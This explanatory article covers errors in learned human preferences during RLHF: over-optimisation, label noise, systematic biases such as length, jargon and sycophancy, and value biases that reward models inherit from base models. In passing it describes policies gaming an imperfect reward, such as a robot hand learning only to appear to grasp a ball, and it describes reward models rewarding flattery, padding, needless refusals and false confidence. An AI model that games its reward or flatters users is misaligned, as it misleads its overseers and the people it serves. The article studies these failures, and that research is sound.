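# As human feedback gets cheaper, do alignment errors move from noisy labels to built-in assumptions?

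## Where errors in learned preferences come from

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their outputs. Engineers use it when they can recognise a good output, such as a helpful answer or a natural-looking robot movement, but cannot write down a rule that defines one. The method became widely known through ChatGPT and is now one stage in the training of most chatbots. Human judgements cost money and take time, so developers increasingly use fewer of them or have another model supply them. This makes training cheaper, but it may also change the kind of mistake that ends up in the trained system.

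### From judgements to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes in detail the three steps of training a language model on human preferences. First, developers fine-tune a base model, a large network that has learned to predict text, on example conversations until it answers questions instead of merely continuing them. Second, they collect many preference pairs and use them to train a reward model. An annotator creates each pair by reading two outputs for the same prompt and marking the better one, and the trained reward model takes a prompt and an output and returns a score. Third, developers run reinforcement learning on the language model, now called the policy. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

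Somewhere in this process "this one is better" has to become a number. The usual tool is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each output has a score r, and the probability that a judge prefers output A to output B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two outputs have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored output a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimizing a loss, which for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the chosen output. The loss is about 0.05 if that probability was 95% and about 3 if it was 5%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, describes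 this as logistic regression on score differences. Like any regression, it can fit its data very well and still be badly off for inputs unlike any in the data.

A reward model is usually a language model with one small extra layer that outputs a score. It inherits what the base model learned in pretraining, so the same labels can produce different reward models from different base models.

Developers also limit how far the policy moves from its starting model by subtracting a penalty from the score. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the two models' probabilities differ. Best-of-n sampling is a cruder way to optimise that changes no weights. It draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, so a larger n means stronger optimisation.

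### Training past the useful point

Because the score is an imperfect measure of quality, optimising for it beyond some point keeps raising the score while true quality falls, which is called over-optimisation. The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To avoid the cost of human raters, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They called it the gold model, after gold labels, which are trusted judgements that researchers use to check other labels or scores. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, which the team used to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against the smaller models and tracked the scores from both the smaller models and the gold model.

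The small model's score rose throughout, but the gold score peaked and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, α is the initial rate of gain and β determines how quickly the gain reverses. The peak is at d = α/(2β). Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve with a logarithmic term.

The labels in this experiment contained no mistakes, because the gold model's scores defined true quality and the output with the higher score was always labeled as better. Careless annotators therefore cannot have caused the fall. Gao and colleagues also worked out the effect of independent noise in the reward model's scores. Suppose the score equals true quality plus an independent random error, and both are normally distributed. Selecting for a high score then partly selects for positive errors. True quality still rises, but only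 by Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)) times as much as the score. A fall requires either a more unusual distribution of errors or some other mechanism.

Gao and colleagues favour the explanation that optimisation moves the policy away from the kind of output in the training pairs. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may generalise that longer is always better, and the policy then produces answers far longer than any that the labels covered. They had seen over-long answers in other experiments of the same type, but did not isolate this cause for the curves they measured. Methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a reward model, provide some supporting evidence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall with these methods, using GPT-4's verdicts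 as a stand-in for true quality, and finds that smaller models extrapolate more strongly on simple features such as length.

### Four sources of error

The most familiar source of error is label noise, meaning random mistakes in the feedback. For a given true answer, the chance of a mistake does not depend on what the output looks like. For example, an annotator might misclick or pick the worse of two nearly equal answers. The Bradley–Terry formula allows for these mistakes by giving the worse output some chance of winning, and they average out with enough labels.

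A recent experiment shows that a reward model can tolerate a lot of label noise. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the design of Gao and colleagues with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. In one version, they drew the labels at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, and 33.6% differed from the noise-free labels. The best achievable gold score still followed the same type of curve as the number of comparisons grew, although the fit loosened somewhat (R² fell from about 0.99 to about 0.95 for their smallest reward model). In their theory, noise changes the constant in front of the curve but not its shape.

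Systematic label error is a repeated mistake in the feedback that depends on a feature of the output, such as its length or flattery, so it does not cancel as labels accumulate. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) similarly makes a formal distinction between uniform and non-uniform noise, based on how the chance of a wrong label depends on the pair being compared. Gao and colleagues mention an early case in which people rated videos of a robotic hand, and the hand learned only to appear to grasp a ball. Every annotator saw the same misleading view, so adding more annotators would have reinforced the error.

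Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) explain in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that differences between raters act like extra noise and shrink with averaging if they are independent and centred on a stable preference, but a persistent shift in one direction survives aggregation and enters the reward model. They hypothesise that stressful working conditions cause such a shift, but this has not yet been established. There is better evidence for a bias towards sycophancy. They cite Sharma and colleagues, who found in existing preference data that people tend to prefer responses that match a user's views.

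Even when every label is correct, there may be too few to train a good reward model. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, reward models of every size stayed close to chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Four passes over the same data did not improve the gold score, but four times as much data improved it substantially, so the models lacked information rather than training time. Above the threshold, returns diminish fast. Aouad and colleagues derive a ceiling on the gain in true quality that grows with the square root of either the KL divergence the developer allows or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the range of their experiment, the square root of the logarithm rises by only about 40%. The same result implies that a developer with fewer comparisons should stop optimising sooner.

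The remaining source of error is inductive bias, which is everything other than the current labels that determines how a learner generalises, including its architecture, pretraining, training method and modelling assumptions. Every learner needs an inductive bias because any finite set of preference pairs fits many scoring functions, and these can disagree completely about unlabelled outputs. If the longer answer in each pair is also the more informative, "prefer long" and "prefer informative" fit the labels equally well, and only inductive bias determines which one the model learns. *From Approximation to Emergence* makes the general point that a reward is underdetermined outside the coverage of the data. Shortage and inductive bias are therefore closely connected, since a gap in the labels does no harm if the learner happens to fill it correctly.

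Some inductive biases persist no matter how many labels are collected. The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that a single score can represent everyone's preferences. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives a counterexample with three answers, where two thirds of judgements favour the first over the second, two thirds favour the second over the third, and two thirds favour the third over the first. Groups of people with different tastes can easily produce such a cycle without anyone being mistaken. Under the formula, each two-thirds majority requires a score gap of log 2, so the gaps around the cycle should add up to 3 log 2, but score gaps around a cycle always add up to zero. The best a reward model can do is give all three answers the same score, which wrongly predicts an even split on each pair, and collecting more labels would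 not correct this error.

Dong and colleagues also show that a reward model's excess loss splits exactly into two parts. One comes from treating different answers as the same, and the other from giving each answer a single score when such scores cannot represent the preferences. A richer internal representation shrinks the first part and tends to enlarge the second. On real preference data, including ratings of jokes and sushi, the total was often lowest when the representation had an intermediate level of detail.

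*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines systems that infer a person's goals from their actions, using an assumed model of how people behave. In the worst case, an arbitrarily small error in that model can put the inferred reward far from the true one, but showing this required human biases tailored to the exact actions in the data set. The paper also gives a smoothness condition that rules out such constructions and that held for many of the natural human biases tested. Under this condition, the expected squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the error in the human model, so a more accurate model guarantees a tighter bound on the reward error.

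### Two ways for feedback to get cheaper

A developer can save money by collecting fewer human labels, but the learned preferences then depend more on inductive bias. Or the developer can keep the number of labels high by having machines produce them. AI feedback consists of labels or scores from a model instead of a person. The model is often a judge, which is a language model prompted or trained to grade outputs. If a task has a definite answer, the labels can come from a checker, which is an automatic test such as an answer comparison or a set of unit tests for code.

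Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a label from a strong model costs less than a cent. As a rule of thumb, he describes human data as "high-noise and low-bias" and synthetic data as "low-noise and high-bias", where bias means systematic label error. This seems right as a rough guide, but it understates the bias in human data, given what Sharma and colleagues found about flattery.

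When a model produces the labels, one error can also belong to both categories. The judge model has its own pretraining and inductive bias. If these lead it to favour long answers, the labels used to train the reward model will repeat that mistake. The error is then both inductive bias in the judge and systematic label error in the reward model's training data.

### A worked example

A very small learner shows how these sources trade off. Suppose it has to estimate one number, say how much better people find answers with examples than answers without. Each label equals the true number plus a random error with variance 25, so a typical label is off by 5. The learner also starts with a prior guess, which stands in for its inductive bias, and it gives this guess the weight of k labels. After n labels its estimate is the weighted average of the guess and the labels, and its expected squared error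 is

(k/(n+k))² × (prior error)² + n × (noise variance)/(n+k)²

The first term is the error left by the wrong guess, and the second is the error left by the noise. As an example, suppose k = 100 and the guess is off by 1.

| Labels (n) | Error from the prior | Error from noise | Total error | Prior's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.00010 | 0.00245 | 0.00255 | 4% |
| 100 | 0.250 | 0.0625 | 0.3125 | 80% |
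| 10 | 0.826 | 0.021 | 0.847 | 98% |

With plentiful labels nearly all the remaining error is noise. With ten labels nearly all of it is the guess.

In the noise column, the error is smaller at n = 10 than at n = 100, because ten labels barely move the learner from its starting point. If a developer trained several such learners on different samples of labels, their estimates would typically lie 0.25 from their common average with 100 labels each, but only 0.14 with 10 labels each. The learners with 10 labels agree more closely, although their total error is almost three times as large. A developer who took agreement as a sign of accuracy would wrongly conclude that fewer labels gave better estimates.

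A weight of 100 labels is too high for a guess this poor, and a weight of 25 would minimise the error. That change would not reverse the shift, because the prior's share would still fall from 71% at ten labels to 20% at a hundred and well under 1% at ten thousand.

The quality of the guess matters more. If the guess is off by 0.1 instead of 1 and k stays at 100, then at ten labels the prior contributes 0.008 to the error and noise contributes 0.021. The total is about 0.03, and noise is again the larger part. Even the poor guess helps at ten labels. A learner with no prior, which just averages its ten labels, would have an error of 25/10 = 2.5. Switching from that learner to the one with the poor guess would raise the prior's share of the error from zero to 98%, but it would also cut the total error by two thirds, to 0.85.

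A model of machine labels also needs a shift that every label shares. Suppose this shift is 0.5, human labels have no shift, both kinds have the same noise per label, and there is no prior. At Lambert's prices, $100 buys roughly 100 human labels or at least 10,000 machine labels, and either set leaves a squared error of about 0.25. Spending $1,000 reduces the error from human labels to 0.025, but the error from machine labels stays at about 0.25 however many more are bought.

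Real reward models estimate far more than one number, and the number of relevant labels varies with the kind of output. A reward model trained on 90,000 comparisons may have thousands that bear on ordinary answers and none that bear on an answer five times the usual length. Optimisation moves the policy towards such long answers if they score well. A learner with plenty of labels overall can therefore be in the bottom row of the table for the outputs that optimisation favours, which fits what Gao and colleagues saw with noise-free labels.

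### Two claims to test

Developers know the symptoms of a faulty reward, such as padding, flattery and needless refusals. Lambert considers it an open question which types of errors in training cause them. Two claims about cheaper feedback, if true, would partly answer that question.

The first claim is that inductive bias accounts for a larger share of error as the number of human labels falls. The claim is about the share of error rather than the amount, and the worked example shows how easily the two can diverge. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) also separates share from amount, for errors measured by sampling a model repeatedly. The claim would be false if pretraining had become so good that noise caused most of the error in learners with few labels, as it did for the learner with the better guess. It would also lose much of its meaning if the remaining errors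 were in machine-made labels, because whether those errors count as inductive bias depends on which model is being considered.

The second claim is that such errors are harder to detect. Noise causes disagreement between annotators, or between models trained on different samples, but a shared wrong guess does not. But a consistent error is always present, so a modest number of gold labels might reveal it. The number needed depends on the quality of the labels. In the worked example, the learners with ten labels are off by about 0.9 on average. To detect an error of that size at two standard errors, a developer would need about 120 more labels of the ordinary kind, twelve times as many as each learner had for training. If an expert's labels were typically off by 1, instead of 5 like the ordinary ones, five expert labels would be enough.

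## Large sets of human preference labels

The main public datasets of human preferences hold tens or hundreds of thousands of comparisons. At that size, random mistakes should mostly average out, as they do in the top row of the worked example. How far this holds depends on how often people's labels are wrong and whether their mistakes are random.

### How often the labels are wrong

Much of the evidence concerns HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. It contains 160,800 pairs of chatbot answers, which annotators compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) cites 63% agreement between the dataset's researchers and its annotators. The 50 people Wu recruited for a separate experiment matched the existing labels 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

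Agreement with the researchers is an imperfect measure of the annotators' accuracy, because the researchers can also be wrong. Suppose every comparison has a true answer. If the researchers were always right, 63% agreement means the annotators were wrong 37% of the time. If both groups made independent mistakes at the same rate e, they would agree with probability (1 − e)² + e², which equals 0.63 when e is about 0.25.

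*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) gives another estimate. Its reward model, even after training on the dataset, scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of the pairs. GPT-4 Turbo, used to label the same data, matched the human label on 86% of the pairs that the reward model ranked as the annotators did both before and after training on HH-RLHF, but on only 34% of the pairs that it ranked the other way both times. The pairs on which both models differ from the annotators may be labelling mistakes, or the two models may reflect a standard of helpfulness that the annotators did not use.

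The highest estimate comes from *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which ran Cleanlab, a software library for finding label errors, on five public datasets. Cleanlab flagged 38.97% of the samples in HH-RLHF and 47.77% in SHP, both collections of human preferences. It flagged only 6.09% in UltraFeedback (which a language model labelled), 3.58% in HelpSteer and 1.44% in PKU-SafeRLHF.

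Cleanlab trains a classifier to predict the labels and flags those that differ from its confident predictions. Such a flag is weaker evidence of a mistake than a second opinion from an expert. The method also assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on the true label, whereas Pan and colleagues themselves argue that in preference data it varies from item to item. They also count 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF, exactly twice the number of pairs, so they seem to have judged each answer on its own.

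Judging each answer on its own would inflate the estimate of wrong labels. An annotator who picks the less bad of two poor answers has made no mistake, but a classifier that sees only the winner will predict that it lost, and the label will look wrong. The three datasets with low estimates all use ratings of individual answers, which fits this explanation. For HH-RLHF, it is reasonable to guess that a quarter of the labels are wrong, while two fifths is probably too high.

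### Why random flips do little damage

Suppose that a fraction p of careful judgements would favour answer A over answer B, and that a random mistake then reverses each label with probability e. The share of labels for A becomes

q = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = (1 − 2e)p + e

Subtracting one half from both sides gives q − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½). The majority shrinks but doesn't reverse as long as e is below one half, so the ranking stays the same. At e = 0.2, a preference of 80% appears as 68%.

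Flips shrink a majority's margin, so more labels are needed to tell it from an even split. The number needed grows with one over the square of the margin, so flips multiply it by 1/(1 − 2e)², or about 2.8 at e = 0.2. Estimating the exact size of this majority takes about 3.8 times as many labels as it would without flips, because votes closer to an even split also vary more.

By the first measure, HH-RLHF is equivalent to about 40,000 clean comparisons if a quarter of its labels are wrong, and to almost 8,000 if 39% are wrong. Both figures are above the roughly 2,000 comparisons that the reward models of Gao and colleagues needed to do better than chance, although their data were different.

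Flipped labels distort the size of preferences more than their direction. If 20% of labels are flipped, an 80% preference appears as 68%, which shrinks the score gap under the Bradley–Terry formula from 1.39 to 0.75. The gaps also stop adding up. If A beats B by 1.39 and B beats C by 1.39, A should beat C by 2.77. After the flips, the first two gaps each appear as 0.75, but the third appears as 1.18 instead of 1.51, so no set of scores fits all three comparisons.

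A developer who knows e can correct for this. In 2024 Chowdhury and colleagues proposed robust DPO, which builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO keeps the Bradley–Terry loss but replaces an answer's score with a constant times log(π/π₀), where π is the probability that the policy gives to the answer and π₀ is the probability under the starting model. Robust DPO calculates this loss twice for each pair, once with the answers in the recorded order and once with them reversed:

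corrected loss = [(1 − e) × loss(recorded) − e × loss(reversed)] / (1 − 2e)

At e = 0.2 the two weights are 1.33 and −0.33. When the loss is averaged over the random flips, the unwanted terms cancel and the loss on clean labels remains. The correction does not recover lost information, so the developer still needs the extra labels. It also relies on every pair having the same flip rate.

To test how much random flipping ordinary reward models tolerate, Wu swapped up to 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF before training two models, one with 86 million parameters and the other with 2 billion. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and with 30% swapped the smaller model still ranked more than 61% of test pairs correctly. The average score gap between chosen and rejected answers fell faster, halving at 16% swapped for the smaller model and at 33% for the larger one.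 These results fall on either side of the 25% that the formula predicts for close pairs, whatever noise the dataset already contained.

At 50% the labels contain no information. Wu used the resulting reward model to pick the best of up to 64 answers, and the picks were no better than random ones. Yet the model's scores correlated with answer length at 0.39, up from 0.16 with the original labels. Random labels cannot, on average, teach a preference for length, so this one must be an inductive bias from the base model or the training procedure, which is rarely seen in isolation.

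### Mistakes that follow a pattern

The reassuring result doesn't hold when the chance of a mistake depends on the pair. Wu also swapped 30% of the labels selectively. Swapping labels on the pairs with the clearest winners left most of the signal intact, but swapping them on the closest pairs nearly destroyed it in both reward models. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) tested flips whose probability varied with the pair, for example with the lengths of the answers, and reports that DPO and a related method, SimPO, lost accuracy rapidly as these flips became more common.

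Filters designed for noisy labels may miss these mistakes. Pan and colleagues' filter drops labels that contradict the labels of similar answers, and they acknowledge that it could fail if the noise resembles a real pattern. When annotators consistently favour long answers, similar answers are mislabelled in the same way, so the filter finds no contradiction.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) traces such patterns from training data to reward models. It studies length, structure (formatting as a list), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, annotators chose the list in 65.5% of pairs where only one answer was a list, and the answer with jargon in 54.4% of pairs where only one contained jargon.

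To isolate each feature, the researchers built counterfactual pairs, two versions of an answer that differ mainly in that feature. For example, a language model rewrote an answer to add jargon, then rewrote the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites with each other, instead of with the original, reduces the influence of side effects from rewriting. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and four reward models scored the same pairs.

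| Feature added | How often reward models favoured it | How often people favoured it | Unanimous human votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | 14 of 89 |
| Structure | 89.5% | about as often | 40 of 95 |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | 29 of 91 |
| Sycophancy | slightly less than people | about 50% | 19 of 85 |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much less often | 56 of 98 |

The last column is derived from the paper's agreement rates, which leave out ties and fully split votes. Reward models relied far more than people did on length, jargon and vagueness, but not on structure or sycophancy. Across all pairs, the features had an average correlation of −0.12 with human preferences and +0.36 with a reward model's.

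The reward models contradicted the human majority in 39.4% of cases, but part of this must be noise in the votes. On length, the three judges were unanimous less often than three coin tosses would be, although the option of voting for a tie lowers the rate of agreement expected by chance. The differences in the averages are harder to explain as noise, because random flips pull any share towards 50% and so would make people look fonder of long answers and jargon than they are.

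Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models amplify small imbalances in their training data. Jargon fits this explanation, since annotators favoured it only slightly. If they are right, the error comes from both a pattern in the labels and an inductive bias towards simple features. The experiment cannot show how much each contributed, because all four reward models learned from the same collection of about 80,000 pairs. That collection is also not purely human, as it includes OffsetBias, a set of synthetic pairs.

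A small number of targeted labels helped considerably. The researchers fine-tuned the reward models on 500 extra pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness. In every pair, the answer with the feature was the worse one. The models then favoured jargon about 23% of the time, close to the human rate, and length 45.2% of the time. Average scores on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, fell by only about 0.9%. The original 80,000 pairs had lacked these contrasts, and more pairs of the same kind would probably not have supplied them.

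Stronger reward models still have biases of this sort. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the leader on the newer benchmark RewardBench 2. Each model compared a wrong answer to a school mathematics problem with a correct one of similar length, and then with a correct one padded from about 170 words to about 480. A model without a length bias would be equally accurate both times. The oldest model did much better when the correct answer was padded, while several newer ones did worse. The newer models' developers had curated their data to remove the preference for long answers, which seems to have created the opposite bias.

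All five models also scored wrong answers higher when the answers were direct than when they began with "I'm not entirely sure". When a correct answer began that way, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Fein and colleagues reduced the length and uncertainty biases by removing a single direction from a model's internal representation of the answer. Sycophancy and sensitivity to the writing styles of particular language models were resistant to this method. The experiments show that the biases persist in good reward models but do not trace them to particular labels.

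Annotators' working conditions could also create patterns in labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesise that stress shifts what annotators reward, and calculate how a small shift would affect training. If stress affects 20% of judgements and makes annotators 15 percentage points more likely to choose a comforting answer in those cases, an even split becomes 53%, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.12. In the ideal case, optimisation multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the weight of the KL penalty. When λ = 0.1, the odds increase by a factor of 3.3.

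Annotators who work under the same conditions also add less information than the same number of independent annotators. For example, 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only about as much information as 48 independent annotators.

The paper's algebra is correct, but its inputs are all illustrative. Its evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation, and it has no measurements from people who label preferences. Its most direct prediction is that annotators come to prefer unconditionally validating answers as they see more distressing material, but testing this would require records that only the companies have.

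### Real disagreement and preferences formed on the spot

All the noise estimates above assume that each comparison has a true answer. A 60:40 split might mean that everyone prefers A and 40% of the labels are mistakes, or that 40% of people sincerely prefer B, with no mistakes. The flip formula gives q = 0.6 in both cases (p = 1, e = 0.4 and p = 0.6, e = 0), so collecting more single votes cannot distinguish them.

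In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) assume that each pair of responses has a hidden true preference. They estimate annotators' reliability from how well their votes match it, and they train less on pairs that reliable annotators disagree about. They describe the hidden preference as a statistical summary that need not be the one correct answer. Even so, their method would rate both careless annotators and careful ones with unusual tastes as unreliable.

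Asking the same person twice is more informative, because someone with a sincere minority view should give the same answer again. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) use repeated ratings from two datasets to argue that many labels do not record a preference at all. In the PRISM dataset, one annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone's ratings of identical content differed by at least 15 points, and classed 25 as having no real preference behind them and 14 as preferences formed on the spot. In the PluriHarms dataset, annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. For prompts with the same meaning but different wording, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

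Ghafouri and colleagues argue that this inconsistency is systematic, whereas random inconsistency would do little harm in a large dataset. The less consistent annotators in PluriHarms rated harm 13 points lower on average, and excluding the most inconsistent ones changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts.

But random carelessness could produce the same result on a bounded scale. If most prompts deserve ratings above the midpoint, haphazard ratings will lower the average and make careless annotators look lenient. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that the inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks, which weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out. They leave open whether filtering annotators would improve a reward model.

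Pairwise comparisons don't have this midpoint problem, because random flips never push a majority past an even split. But these comparisons can still record weak preferences. In Wu's experiment, 50 people chose between two answers and then justified their choice. In 200 trials, the page presented the rejected answer as their choice, and 91% of the time they did not object. Some praised the substituted answer in detail. This suggests that many choices were close enough for people to defend either answer. The 91% is not a rate of wrong labels, because participants made their choices before the swap.

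A preference formed on the spot can cause either kind of label error. It acts as noise if mood or chance tips the choice, but as systematic error if the length or confidence of an answer does. A small influence of that second kind matters most in close pairs, which are also where selective swapping did the most damage in Wu's reward models.

### How much of the error was noise

Most of the visible mistakes in these datasets may well be random. If a quarter of the labels in HH-RLHF are wrong, even a reward model that had learned the true preferences perfectly would contradict a quarter of them, which is close to the 26% that Revel and colleagues measured.

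Large datasets, however, remove most of the effect of such mistakes and leave the systematic ones in place. In the example about stress, the shift was 3 points. With 100 labels on evenly matched pairs, the typical random error in the share of votes is 5 points, which hides the shift. With 10,000 labels, the error is half a point, one-sixth of the shift. The error and the shift are equal at about 280 labels. A dataset of 80,000 or 160,000 pairs has far more than that for common features such as length, though perhaps not for rare ones.

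Random noise therefore probably explains little of the padding, jargon and false confidence that reward models encourage. Systematic patterns in the labels, exaggerated by the learners, are a better explanation. This is a judgement about the balance of the evidence, since none of these experiments divided a reward model's total error among its sources. It also changes what the first claim about cheaper feedback would mean. If inductive bias causes a larger share of the harmful errors when human labels are scarce, much of that increase would have to replace systematic label error, because noise caused only a small share to begin with.

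## The same preference labels on different base models

More labels may also fail to remove what a reward model inherits from its base model. Researchers can test this by training reward models from different base models on the same labels and checking whether the reward models become more similar as labels are added.

The worked example shows what such a test measures. Suppose two of its learners receive the same n labels but start from different prior guesses, g₁ and g₂, each with the weight of k labels. Their estimates then differ by

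k/(n + k) × (g₁ − g₂)

The labels and any mistakes in them cancel out, so the gap comes entirely from the guesses. It shrinks to half its original size at n = k and to a tenth at n = 9k.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of this kind in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They compared reward models built on Llama and Gemma, the open model families from Meta and Google, using first public reward models and then ones they trained themselves.

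### Scoring every one-word answer

Their method, exhaustive token search, comes from *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025). Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3 and about 256,000 for Gemma. The researchers had a reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This gives a complete ranking for that question, whereas sampling answers from a chatbot would miss most of the vocabulary.

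The test covered ten public reward models from the leaderboard of RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. Six were built on Llama and four on Gemma. One developer had trained a model on each base with the same preference data. The Gemma version scored variants of "love" highest, while the Llama version scored "freedom" highest.

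To see what made rankings similar, the researchers compared all the models in pairs. Whether two models shared a base explained 27% of the variance in similarity when it was the only predictor. But when the regression also included developer, size and RewardBench rank, the rank accounted for most of that effect. In the best-fitting combination, the coefficient was 0.69 for RewardBench rank and 0.05 for the base model.

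We can't really separate the two explanations using these ten models, because three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters and ranked above all six Llama-based ones, which had 3 to 8 billion. The ten models also aren't independent observations. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data.

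### Agency and communion

The 2026 study replaced impressions of single words with word lists from psychology. "Agency" covers concern with individual goals (freedom, success, ability), and "communion" covers concern with relationships (love, family, friendship). The dictionary gives many entries as stems, such as "achiev". The researchers completed these by hand because automatic completion would have turned "win" into "winter".

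They also expanded the original question into 54 prompts. Half ask for the best thing and half for the worst. Each half combines three adjectives (such as "best" and "greatest"), three scopes (such as "ever" and "in the world") and three ways of requesting a single word. The negative prompts are a useful check because a reward model that gives "love" a high score in any context would also rank it highly as the worst thing ever, while one that treats love as good should rank it low.

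On the positive prompts, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed on the negative prompts. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d), conventionally a small to medium effect. If the rankings were normally distributed, a random one from the higher group would be higher than a random one from the lower group about 61% of the time, so the groups overlap heavily.

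The contrast is clearer among the top-ranked answers, which matter most when a policy is trained to maximise the score. The ten best answers included an average of five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, compared with 3.67 and 2.33 for the Llama-based models. Even the Llama-based models had more communion than agency words in their top ten, so they favour agency only relative to Gemma. Christian and colleagues did not train chatbots on these reward models, so any effect on a chatbot's behaviour is an inference.

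A second dictionary, which covers authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity, gave weaker results. The two families differed on all five with positive prompts, but only the difference in care reversed with negative prompts. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher with both kinds of prompt. That looks more like a general tendency to score certain words highly than a difference in values. Most of the ten models in the earlier study showed a similar tendency, giving higher scores to words that are more common in English.

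### Tracing the difference to the base models

If the reward models inherited this difference, it should already be present in Llama and Gemma. The researchers looked at the log probabilities that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B assigned to 82 nouns from the lists as answers to the same prompts. They found the same pattern, including the reversal on negative prompts, in both the instruction-tuned models and the versions with pretraining alone. The result for the pretrained versions matters because companies usually train their instruction-tuned models on preference labels too, so a difference that appeared only in those models could have come from Meta's and Google's own labels.

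A second method treats the difference between two language models as a reward. When reinforcement learning includes a KL penalty with weight λ, the ideal policy π₂ multiplies the starting model's probability π₁(y) for each answer y by e^(r(y)/λ) and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = λ log(π₂(y)/π₁(y)) + constant

DPO relies on the same relation. For any two models that give every answer some probability, the formula yields the implicit reward that would turn the first model into the second, even if the second did not come from the first. Christian and colleagues calculated the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama.

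The raw formula gives too much importance to junk. A meaningless token whose probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion has a log ratio of 6.9, while a word that rises from 20% to 60% has only 1.1. The researchers therefore weighted each log ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

score = ½(π₁ + π₂) × log(π₂/π₁)

The word now scores 0.44 and the junk token scores almost zero. As a check, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words, such as "obedience" and "duty", and compared it with the original. With the prompt format used in training, those words ranked as the top ten.

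The comparison of Gemma 2 2B with Llama 3.2 3B covered 85,517 shared tokens. "Freedom" had the highest score, 0.50, and "Love" had the second lowest, −0.39, just above a formatting symbol. The researchers repeated the comparison for 21 pairings of Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion parameters) with Gemma 2 models (2 to 27 billion), and "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in every one.

The gap between the two words generally grew with model size. This doesn't necessarily mean larger models have stronger values, because the score also rises when a model puts more of its probability on one answer.

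### What more labels did

For the controlled runs, the team trained reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. It used the same labels, Bradley–Terry loss and settings for both, and made two passes over the data. The labels came from two non-overlapping datasets, Unified Feedback and Skywork. The team later added a third base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B. The last row of the table describes a pair of models that other researchers trained.

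| Base models compared | Preference pairs | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 13,000, 27,000 and 53,000 (Unified Feedback) | Open, but smaller with more data |
| Llama and Gemma | 77,000 (Skywork) | Narrowed early, then stayed open |
| Llama and Gemma | 106,000 (Unified Feedback) | Largely gone |
| Qwen and either of the others | 106,000 (Unified Feedback) | Open |
| Llama and Gemma, with a regulariser | More than 630,000 (mixed sources) | Large |

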